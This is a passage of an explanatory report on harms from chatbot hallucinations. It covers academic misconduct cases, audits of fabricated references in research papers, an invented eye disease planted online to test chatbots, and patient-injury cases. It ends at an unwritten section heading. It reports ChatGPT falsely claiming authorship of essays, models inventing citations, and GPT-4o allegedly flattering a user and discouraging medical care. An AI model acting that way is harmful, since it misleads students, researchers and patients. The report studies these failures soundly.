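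His parents sued, arguing that the school had not made its rules on AI clear and had punished him too harshly. They asked the court to remove the detention from his record and raise his grade to a B while the case went on. The school's handbook banned "unauthorized use of technology" in assessments but did not mention AI. However, the pupil had attended a lesson on citing it. The family's lawyer told WBUR that AI was everywhere and that "we need to get with the times" (*A Hingham high schooler was punished for using AI*, 2024).

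On 20 November 2024, Levenson, a federal magistrate judge, refused the request. He found that staff had reasonable grounds to conclude that the pupil had cheated, and that the penalties were within the school's discretion. The decision was preliminary, and the lawyer told the Hingham Anchor that the case would continue (*Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*).

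The lower grade and the detention were real losses, but the hallucinations probably did not cause them. The school punished the pupil for using AI without permission and for presenting its text as his own. Both findings would have stood even if every book had been real. The false references mainly showed that he had not read what he handed in, which is why Levenson cited them. A penalty would count as a documented harm from a hallucination only if a student lost marks because a source was false, for example on a course that allowed AI but required genuine references. The Hingham case doesn't meet that test, and one lawsuit can't show how often other schools and universities impose such penalties.

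### Accusations based on a chatbot's word

In May 2023, an agricultural sciences instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. According to NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023), he emailed the class that he had tested each paper twice and that ChatGPT had labeled every one as its own. He said they would receive an "X", the university's mark for incomplete work. Inside Higher Ed reported that students he judged to have used ChatGPT would get a zero.

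ChatGPT had no way to determine whether it had written the essays. It kept no searchable record of the text it had produced for other people, and a student's essay contains no record of who wrote it. Its "yes" was therefore a hallucination, a claim about a past event with no support in the material the instructor had supplied. A "yes" would be a hallucination even for a paper that ChatGPT had written, because it would be correct only by luck.

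Reddit users pasted the instructor's own email into ChatGPT and asked whether AI had written it. TweakTown's *Professor fails his entire class after ChatGPT told him they all cheated* quotes ChatGPT as replying that it had written the email. The next sentence states that ChatGPT would have no record of helping with an email.

Testing each paper twice did not make the method safer either, because a model can repeat the same error. A test that gives the same result for every paper cannot show which ones came from ChatGPT. Suppose five students in a class of 50 had used ChatGPT. A "yes" for all 50 papers would wrongly flag the other 45 students, and the chance that any given paper came from ChatGPT would still be one in ten.

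Dedicated AI-text detectors, such as Turnitin's, fail in a different way. They score a paper on patterns that are more common in machine writing and flag it if the score is high enough. A false flag can have equally serious consequences for an honest student, but it is a classification error, and testers can measure how often it happens by running the detector on essays whose authors they know. The Hingham teacher treated Turnitin's flag as a reason to look further and found independent evidence in the editing history.

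Early coverage overstated what happened to the Texas students. The Independent's *Texas professor misuses ChatGPT and fails most of class for AI plagiarism* was one of several reports that they had failed. Texas A&M University-Commerce said in a statement that nobody failed the class or was barred from graduating because of the issue. Some students received a temporary grade of X while the instructor looked into their work. By the time of the statement, the university had cleared several students and issued their grades, one student had admitted using ChatGPT in the course, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment. The instructor later reversed his position, according to *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023), a report by the local public radio station KETR.

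The harm was brief, but it is the best documented in these education cases. The instructor's email records the false output, his acceptance of it and what he planned to do, and the university confirmed that students' grades were delayed as a result.

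## How much invented material has entered literature searches and published research?

Researchers who ask a chatbot for earlier work on a topic can get a list that mixes real references with fabricated ones, and some of the fabricated ones end up in published papers. The main audits all report a sharp rise in these since 2024, but their estimates of the number differ. For biomedical papers in the second half of 2025, the two largest audits imply rates that differ by a factor of about 27.

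### Asking a chatbot for references

A chatbot that answers from memory usually gets the details of a famous paper right. On a more obscure topic, it may combine a real researcher's name with a plausible title and a well-known journal. Nature (2026) describes a researcher, Cabanac, who found a citation with a title much like that of his 2021 preprint (a paper posted online before peer review). The citation named Nature as the journal, but Nature had never published the paper, and the identifier did not lead to his preprint.

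For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 fields of computer science. They counted a reference as invented if they found no closely matching title in scholarly databases or on the web. The invented share ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 51% for GPT-5. It also varied by field. The DeepSeek model invented 2.6% of its references in computer vision and over half in its worst field. Across all the models, 28% of the references dated 2000 were invented, as were 99% of those dated 2025, a year about which the models had seen little or no text. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because a fixed quota may push a model to keep adding references after it runs out of papers it remembers.

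Earlier experiments produced a similar range. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of references in experiments from 2023 to 2025. In one of the last, published in November 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues tested ChatGPT on mental-health research. ChatGPT invented about a fifth of its references and made errors in nearly half of the rest. Mallett's headline, *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time* (2025), appears to combine these figures, which would count real papers with a wrong detail as inventions. All the models in these tests are now more than a year old.

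Xu and colleagues saw no consistent improvement when they switched on web search, even though it should help by letting a model copy references from pages it has found. However, they used a third-party service that may not have activated the developers' full search tools. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that search-connected products cited. They classed an address as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it.

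By this measure, ten products invented between 3% and 13% of the addresses they cited. The highest rate came from the "deep research" mode of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report. It cited about 113 addresses per report and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15. OpenAI's deep research tool cited about 41 per report and invented 3.5%, or one or two. Eight products that ran a simpler search invented 4.8% overall.

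These rates are much lower than those for models working from memory, but they are for web addresses rather than bibliographic references. The method would count a real page as invented if the archive had never copied it, and would pass an address that opens even if the page did not support the claim. The ten products date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

False references can also get into a manuscript outside a literature search. In 2025, two scientists in Israel published a commentary on the ageing brain in the journal PNAS. They had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers, which are record numbers in a medical database, into formatted references. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases, and PNAS retracted the commentary in July 2026. Because the scientists had started with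 identifiers, the errors arose during formatting, which many authors would regard as clerical work.

Maxim Topaz, a health-AI researcher at Columbia University, had a similar experience when he used a chatbot to polish a commentary. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had checked the references because he knew about hallucination, but had missed a false one that the tool had added. A journal editor queried it, and the episode led him to start one of the two large audits.

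### Counting references that match no title

The larger estimate comes from Zhao and colleagues, who examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, mainly from 2020 to 2025. They searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues of scholarly work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a match for 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove items that were probably not academic works, which cut the share without a match to 2.33%. Correcting badly extracted titles and searching again cut this to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and called those they still could not verify "unmatched".

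An unmatched reference may be real. It could be an obscure report, or a title that the software garbled. Such cases existed before chatbots, and their share stayed roughly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier level as the normal rate of error and attribute only the excess to hallucination:

estimated invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

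If 0.5% of references had no match in 2021 and 0.9% had none in 2025, the estimated share of false references in 2025 would be the difference, 0.4%. The researchers used a regression instead of simple subtraction, but the principle is the same. The method estimates a rate for a large collection but doesn't show which references are false.

| Collection | Main contents | References examined | Invented share, August 2025 | Invented references that month |
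|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central rate comes from a 10% sample of papers, and its monthly number is an estimate for the whole archive. SSRN has by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the monthly total because it is so large. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections for all of 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

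The unmatched references are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few very bad manuscripts. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references had no match rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which up to a tenth had no match rose by 3.6 points. On PubMed Central, the corresponding rises were 0.02 and 1.4 points. Prestigious journals are affected too. The rate was lowest in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and highest in the bottom tenth, but in between it varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no clear trend.

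Authors who cite invented works tend to be less experienced. Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing invented references with similar papers from the same field and period. When a paper had invented references, its last author had published 62% fewer papers on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central by 2022. Solo authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large teams. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that a paper doesn't exist, and solo authors have no colleague who might notice it.

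Two other findings suggest that language models caused much of the rise. Subfields of arXiv whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates of invented references, with a correlation of 0.44, and the same was true of individual manuscripts. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay occurred because AI search and research assistants arrived later, but they do not test this.

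### Checking identifiers in biomedical papers

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues report the other large audit in *Fabricated citations*, a letter published in The Lancet in May 2026. It covers 2.47 million papers that entered PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. Their software started from each reference's identifier, which should lead to a database record for the cited paper. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the software compared that record with the details in the reference, filtered out harmless differences, and searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The audit counted a title as fabricated if it appeared in none of them, and counted a real paper with the wrong identifier as an ordinary error.

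The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. That share rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 between 1 January and 18 February 2026, roughly ten times the 2023 level. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a 12-fold rise using a different measure, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

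Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. The team checked 97.1 million references, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications it reported. With the filters and human checks, about 91% of the references the system labelled as fabricated really were.

Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check in a 2025 paper on a urological operation were fabricated, all credited to real urologists. Review articles, which summarise other studies, had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers over the whole period, compared with 10.6 for other papers.

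The audit does not establish who or what invented the references. Some may come from paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core authors on 11 papers in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as unrelated as gene editing and gut bacteria. Paper mills can also use chatbots, so a fabricated reference could come from both.

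### Why the two audits disagree

Both audits cover PubMed Central, and both found the sharpest rise in mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues' biomedical sample has about 51 references per paper, so their rate for August 2025 implies

51 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.14 invented references per paper

or about one for every seven papers. Topaz and colleagues' 51.3 per 10,000 papers is about one for every 195.

One reference per seven papers means that fewer than one paper in seven is affected, because some papers have several. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. Even a 2-point rise is about nine times the 0.22% that Topaz and colleagues found for 2025. The audits therefore also disagree about the share of papers affected, though by less.

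A likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with an identifier, which left out 28.5 million of the 125.6 million references in their papers. An invented paper has no database record, so a reference to it will often lack an identifier. If invented references were equally common among the unchecked references, including them would raise the number of invented references by only 29%, and the other audit's rate would still be 21 times higher. To close the whole gap, about one in 86 unchecked references would have to be invented, compared with about one in 7,700 checked references in late 2025. A difference that large is plausible if requiring an identifier excludes most invented references.

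How much the restriction explains depends on which identifiers qualified. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes the checked references as those with a PubMed identifier. Publications outside PubMed don't have one, and invented papers shouldn't either. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes the checked references as having either a PubMed identifier or a DOI, the code that publishers assign to articles. Chatbots often invent DOIs, so if a DOI was enough, the check would have included more of the false references and the restriction would explain less.

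The audit could also have missed fabrications among the references it did check. Topaz and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged references that were false, but not recall, the share of false references that the system flagged. Filters strict enough to prevent thousands of false alarms probably also discard some fabrications. But low recall could explain the whole gap only if the system missed about 96% of the fabricated references, which seems unlikely given that it searched four databases.

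Zhao and colleagues' estimate could also be too high. Their subtraction removes errors that stay constant over time, but not errors that grow. Papers from 2025 cite recent work that databases may not have indexed yet, but databases have had years to index the work cited in 2021. If this raised the unmatched share by 0.1 percentage points, it would account for more than a third of the 0.27% rate for biomedical papers. The Google Scholar search should reduce the problem, and the researchers report that their estimates held up under alternative checks.

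An audit can greatly overstate the number of fabricated citations. İlter reported in January 2026 that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models were "phantoms" that could not be traced to a source. The November version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), withdrew the result. The original software had read references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the next words and fragments of tables looked like citations. İlter then read the references from the surveys' source files and found 13 fabrications among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first version had called phantoms.

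İlter's corrected rate is lower than the 0.39% Zhao and colleagues found for arXiv, where all 50 papers in İlter's sample appeared. But 11 of the 13 fabrications in that sample came from two papers, so a slightly different sample could have given a very different rate. Zhao and colleagues also read about 60% of their arXiv papers from source files, and any constant error in reading the rest would cancel out in the subtraction.

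Topaz and colleagues checked only references with identifiers, which probably explains most of the gap between their count and Zhao and colleagues' estimate. Low recall probably contributes too, and drift in Zhao and colleagues' baseline may as well. Searching for the 28.5 million unchecked references by title would test this directly. For now, Topaz and colleagues' count is best treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to the true number but depends more on assumptions.

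### Conference papers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where reviewers must assess many papers quickly. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) audited all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences, three leading venues for language technology. Software flagged references that mentioned arXiv or those conferences but matched no known title. The researchers then checked these by hand, stopping at the first invented reference in each paper.

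They found 20 affected papers in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, had 154 of the 275, or 3.7% of its own papers. These are minimum figures, because the software ignored references to books and to most other journals and conferences. The manual check was essential, since only one in ten of the papers the software flagged contained an invented reference.

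Badalova and Mayr write that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-text detectors, reported more than 50 hallucinations in submissions to the AI conference ICLR 2026 and 100 in papers accepted by another AI conference, NeurIPS 2025. They also report that the organisers of ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks.

The problem is smaller in computing education. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny and colleagues started with 113,588 references from papers published since 2021, narrowed them to 464 suspicious ones and searched for each by hand. They confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's main conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

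Only 13 of the 30 were entirely fabricated. The other 17 gave the title of a real paper but the wrong authors, and sometimes the wrong year or venue. One had the correct title, conference and DOI of a paper about AI code generation but credited it to three prominent researchers who had not written it. An audit that matches only titles would accept that reference. Zhao and colleagues expect such misattributions to be relatively rare, but they made up more than half of these 30. İlter also found references that combined a real paper's correct identifier with invented authors, so checking that an identifier works can miss misattributions too.

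### Errors that predate AI

Authors made mistakes in their references long before chatbots existed. Topaz and colleagues note that about one in four references in medical journals contains an error. Authors also copy mistakes from one another. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a paper about a method called AugMix in 16 conference papers. The wrong title probably came from a website's "cite" button.

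Xu and colleagues also provide a baseline for AI and computer security conferences. They checked 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at eight of these conferences, including NeurIPS, and reviewed every suspicious reference by hand. From 2020 to 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had at least one reference that was untraceable or had seriously wrong details. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025, or roughly 235 papers. About 130 would have been expected at the earlier rate, so only about 105 were additional. An auditor who looked only at 2025 could easily have blamed AI for all 235.

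Even so, careless citation cannot explain the recent growth. Topaz and colleagues counted only references whose titles matched no publication, which excludes real papers cited with a wrong page number or a misspelled name. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the earlier error rate, and Denny and colleagues found no confirmed hallucinations in papers from 2021 to 2024. Carelessness would also have had to increase suddenly in several fields at about the same time, and most in the subfields that used AI most for writing.

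The cause of any single false reference is harder to establish. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors may get one from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a chatbot themselves. A security paper published in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, cited a conference paper that Xu and colleagues could not find in that conference's proceedings. The cause is clearer in the PNAS case because its authors admitted using Copilot to format their references.

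## What damage does an invented source do once it is published?

Invented references can mislead anyone who copies them, looks up their titles or believes the claims they support. Most stay in the literature because moderators, reviewers and publishers remove few of them.

### How invented references persist

arXiv's moderators reject some manuscripts before they appear on the site. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 of these and found that by August 2025 their rate of invented references was 4.5 times that of accepted manuscripts. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, but careless manuscripts often have other faults that get them rejected. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv pass moderation.

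Peer review catches few of the invented references that reach a journal. The same team took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, checked their journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Journals may do slightly better than this suggests, because the figure leaves out papers they rejected, and some unmatched references may be real but obscure works that authors had no reason to remove. But reviewers seldom look up every reference, and the invented ones that Topaz's team found were hard to spot. CIDRAP reported that they suited the paper's topic, had the correct format and named real researchers.

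After publication, an invented title can become a search result. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. Someone who searches for a suspicious title may find such an entry and conclude that the work exists. The researchers' own audit has the same weakness, because its last step accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. An invented title that several authors had copied could therefore pass as real. Language models also train on open-access papers and could learn invented titles from them, though the researchers did not test this.

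### Correction and retraction

As of February 2026, publishers had acted on only about 45 of the 2,810 papers that Topaz's team flagged, leaving 98.4% without any response. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint in *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026). Some of the papers were only weeks old in February, and the team did not publish its audit until May, so many publishers may not have known about the problem.

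Correction can be slow even when a publisher knows about the problem. In May 2026, the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom. According to Retraction Watch, at least nine of its 31 references named non-existent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the editors to explain and retracted the editorial on 12 November because their answers did not resolve the problem.

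Editors and researchers disagree about whether every paper with a fabricated reference should be retracted. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, argue that all of them should be, because authors are responsible for everything in a paper. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that it depends on how the citation supports the results. In Topaz's audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and he similarly thinks a correction is enough when these are incidental to the findings.

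The argument for correction is sound with respect to a paper's findings. If a team measures blood pressure in 200 patients and cites an invented paper to say that high blood pressure is common, deleting the citation doesn't change the measurements. But so many of the references in the 2025 urological paper described earlier were fabricated that little of the literature it cited was left to support its claims.

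Even an invented reference that is incidental to a paper's argument is a reason to check the rest of the paper, since it shows that the authors cited something they had not read. Topaz's audit can't show how many papers lost support for their conclusions. Mohammad Hosseini, a research-ethics specialist at Northwestern University, criticised it for not separating references that matter to the science from those that don't.

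### The invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, the eye disease mentioned earlier, to show how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. In early 2024, she and her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. They made up a lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "lying loser", and gave him a post at a university that doesn't exist.

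The preprint posted in April, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), described a rare disorder that turns the eyelids pink and affects about one person in 90,000. It reported that software could detect it with 92% accuracy, then stated that "this entire paper is made up". In May the team posted *Bixonimania* (2024), a supposed randomised trial of blue light on "fifty made-up individuals". It listed the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, among its funders.

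A specialist who missed the jokes could still have rejected the May preprint for its scientific errors. It gave the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which spans green to red. It also sorted participants into skin types such as Q and Z, although the scale it named has only six types, numbered I to VI.

Chatbots soon described the disease as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some prompts named the disease, while others asked only about eyelid discolouration from blue light.

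Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. A patient with pink eyelids would therefore usually have been shown several real conditions first.

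She planted the text where Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train models, could collect it. But she told Scientific American that she had not expected the preprints to get through, and was surprised when chatbots picked up both the preprints and the blog posts. The earliest answers may not have come from training data. The first preprint appeared on 26 April, so the April answers either drew on the blog posts or came within days of the preprint. Developers probably could not have retrained their models that quickly, so at least some of the chatbots may have found the pages by searching the web.

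Researchers mentioned the disease too. In November 2024, the journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. One sentence in its discussion described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the May preprint. Osmanovic Thunström believes this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made the disease look more credible to the chatbots, but she offered no test of that.

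Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. Nature reported the experiment on 7 April, and several chatbots then began giving corrected answers. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* for "fabricated and non-authentic content". The preprint had been online for almost two years.

Nothing Banchhor and colleagues measured in their patients depended on the disease being real, so the citation was incidental. They did lose the paper, which harmed identifiable people. But this is not a documented harm from a hallucination, because people wrote the false source and nothing establishes that a chatbot led Banchhor and colleagues to it. None of these accounts identifies a patient who was harmed. Osmanovic Thunström had consulted doctors and patients beforehand to keep the risk low.

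### What a planted source shows about ordinary hallucinations

The experiment is poor evidence about where hallucinations come from, because the chatbots were repeating a source that existed. An ordinary fabricated reference is a single line in a list, with no abstract or results for a chatbot to summarise. Bixonimania had two full papers and two blog posts. Its name was also unique, so a search for it would have turned up no real research to contradict them, whereas a search on a false claim about diabetes would also turn up thousands of genuine papers.

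The experiment is more informative about what happens after a falsehood is published. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false finding whether a person or a model wrote it. Reviewers at Cureus missed a source full of jokes, and a serious-looking one would presumably be harder to catch. A much larger test also suggests that medical language makes falsehoods harder to filter out. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 models and found that existing safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones written in familiar clinical wording.

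The closest ordinary equivalent to bixonimania is a false finding that a model invents and an author includes in the text of a paper. Later readers and chatbots could pick it up in the same way. The reference audits can't show how often this happens, because they count titles and don't check claims.

### Misplaced credit

An invented reference often credits a real person. Zhao and colleagues matched the names in arXiv references to author profiles, accepting a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the author's work. Names in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match a profile, so models often invent the author as well as the title.

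When the names did match, they tended to belong to prominent researchers. These authors had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the authors credited in real references from the same month and field. The share with male names was 6.4 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 7.6%, which implies about 91% compared with about 84%. The researchers call the gender evidence suggestive.

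The direct loss to other scholars is probably small. An invented reference adds to a famous author's citation count only if a database assigns it to that author, and it takes credit from someone else only if the writer would otherwise have cited that person's work. The real papers that chatbots recommend could matter more, because there are far more of them. In papers with invented references, the genuine references were also more often to productive and highly cited authors than in papers of similar subject, date and reference list length. Chatbots may be steering writers towards famous names, but writers who cite invented works also tend to be newcomers, who may know only the famous names in a field. Zhao and colleagues do not show that anyone lost a job, grant or promotion as a result.

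### Searches for works that don't exist

A more immediate harm is the time librarians lose searching for invented sources. A colleague asked Jessica Waite, a librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England, to help find two references from a paper on mental health after bowel surgery. Waite told Retraction Watch that she looked up the journal issues and found different articles in them. She eventually determined that 12 of the paper's 14 references did not exist.

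The account does not include how long this took. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025. If one in ten led to a single 20-minute search by a librarian, the searches would take about 4,900 hours, or nearly three full-time jobs. The one-in-ten rate and the search time are made up for illustration, and the total excludes library requests for works that a chatbot recommended directly to the person asking. Archivists may need longer for each request. A librarian can check a journal issue's table of contents, but an archive may hold boxes of letters that nobody has listed individually, so it is hard to be sure that a particular letter doesn't exist.

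### Do invented references reach patients?

The most serious claim about invented references is that they affect medical care through systematic reviews and clinical guidelines. A systematic review uses a set method to find all the studies on a question, and often combines their results, which is called a meta-analysis. Expert panels use these reviews to write guidelines for doctors. Laura-Maria Peltonen, a co-author of Topaz's audit, warned in a University of Eastern Finland news release that errors could "travel into patient care unnoticed".

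Topaz told ThePrint that other papers had already cited some of the urological paper's fabricated references, and that these also appeared in systematic reviews. In an interview with MedPage Today, reproduced in Awesome Capital's *'Tip of the Iceberg'* (2026), he said his team was finding fabricated citations in clinical guidelines. Neither he nor Peltonen named a review or guideline in these accounts, so readers can't check what the references supported.

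A non-existent trial should rarely get into a meta-analysis. Reviewers need the full paper to extract the number of patients and the results, and they would discover that the trial doesn't exist when they couldn't find the paper. The trial could distort the calculation only if someone also invented the data or used a model that did.

A false claim could spread more easily through ordinary text. Suppose a paper states that a drug halves complications after surgery and cites an invented trial. A review repeats the claim and copies the reference, and a guideline panel then cites the review, but no one looks up the trial. Reviews without a set method are probably more vulnerable to this than systematic reviews, because their authors don't have to extract data from every study.

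Bad evidence from retracted trials can reach clinical guidelines. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on a study of such trials, reports that removing them changed the statistical significance of 16% of meta-analyses and reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4%. Clinical guidelines had cited the distorted reviews in 157 cases. These percentages do not apply to invented references, because a retracted trial has a published paper with numbers that reviewers can put into a calculation.

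To document an injury, researchers would need to find a recommendation that depended on an invented reference, a doctor who followed it and a patient who was harmed as a result. None of these accounts contains such a case. An invented reference in a guideline exposes patients to a risk, but injury by this route is still only plausible. If Topaz's team published a list of the affected guidelines, other researchers could check whether each recommendation still had enough support without the invented references.

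## Have false chatbot answers injured patients?

A patient who asks a chatbot for medical advice can act on a wrong answer the same day, without a doctor or reviewer checking it first. At least one man has poisoned himself after consulting ChatGPT, and at least three lawsuits allege that its advice caused an injury or a death. The public evidence does not establish in any of these cases that an invented fact caused the harm. From the surviving records, bad judgement, missing warnings and encouragement appear to explain more of what went wrong.

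### The bromide poisoning

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital detained him for psychiatric care. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. His doctors described the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025).

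Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* explains that bromide, a chemical relative of chloride once common in sedatives, builds up in the body and impairs nerve cells. The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride), but the advice he found dealt only with sodium, so he decided to cut out chloride instead. After reading in a ChatGPT reply that bromide could take chloride's place, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt for three months. He recovered during a three-week hospital stay and was still well two weeks after he went home.

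The blood test leaves little doubt that bromide caused the injury. The evidence linking the injury to ChatGPT is much weaker, because it comes from what the man told his doctors as he recovered from psychosis. They never saw the conversation, and inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

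If the man received a similar answer, its fault was an omission. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, and his doctors thought the reply he read was probably about such a use. The statement would then have been true, though dangerous to someone planning his meals. ChatGPT would have hallucinated if it had described sodium bromide as safe to eat, but no record shows that it did. The case therefore does not show that a hallucination caused his documented injury. The man might also have found bromide some other way, since removing chloride was his own idea.

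An OpenAI spokesperson referred Live Science to the company's terms, which tell users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

### Scott Winters's pulmonary embolism

On 22 July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unidentified OpenAI employees and investors. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT kept him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, nearly killed him.

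According to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report, Winters was having recurrent dizzy spells in 2025 when GPT-4o, the model his chatbot then used, allegedly advised him to stay at home and limit his movement. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly replied that this was probably nothing dangerous. He was in hospital the next day. According to the lawsuit, his doctors thought that lack of movement had probably caused the embolism.

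These allegations describe bad judgement. A reply that a symptom is "likely" harmless can be disastrous without containing an invented fact, and advice to rest is a recommendation rather than a factual claim. Winters also alleges that early replies told him to consult a professional and later ones did not. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him in religious terms, with lines such as "Even this is under God's watch". After his stay in hospital, it allegedly urged him to skip the rehabilitation his doctors had recommended.

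His lawyers at Tech Justice Law call the advice "inaccurate". To link the advice to the embolism, a court would need to know how much he moved before and after he received it, and whether he would otherwise have seen a doctor. The groin tenderness came only a day before he reached hospital, so the reply about it could only have delayed his treatment briefly. The alleged advice to stay still matters more, because it could have helped cause the clot.

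OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care. He added that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind a medical outcome oversimplifies the problem. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Winters also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. He wants damages, a pause in the rollout of the company's health product until outsiders audit it, and an order that ChatGPT end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help. At the time of the July coverage, the case was newly filed and no court had tested the claims.

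OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o in February 2026. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made the model too flattering, but this doesn't show that flattery affected the replies Winters received.

### Bowen Wan's death

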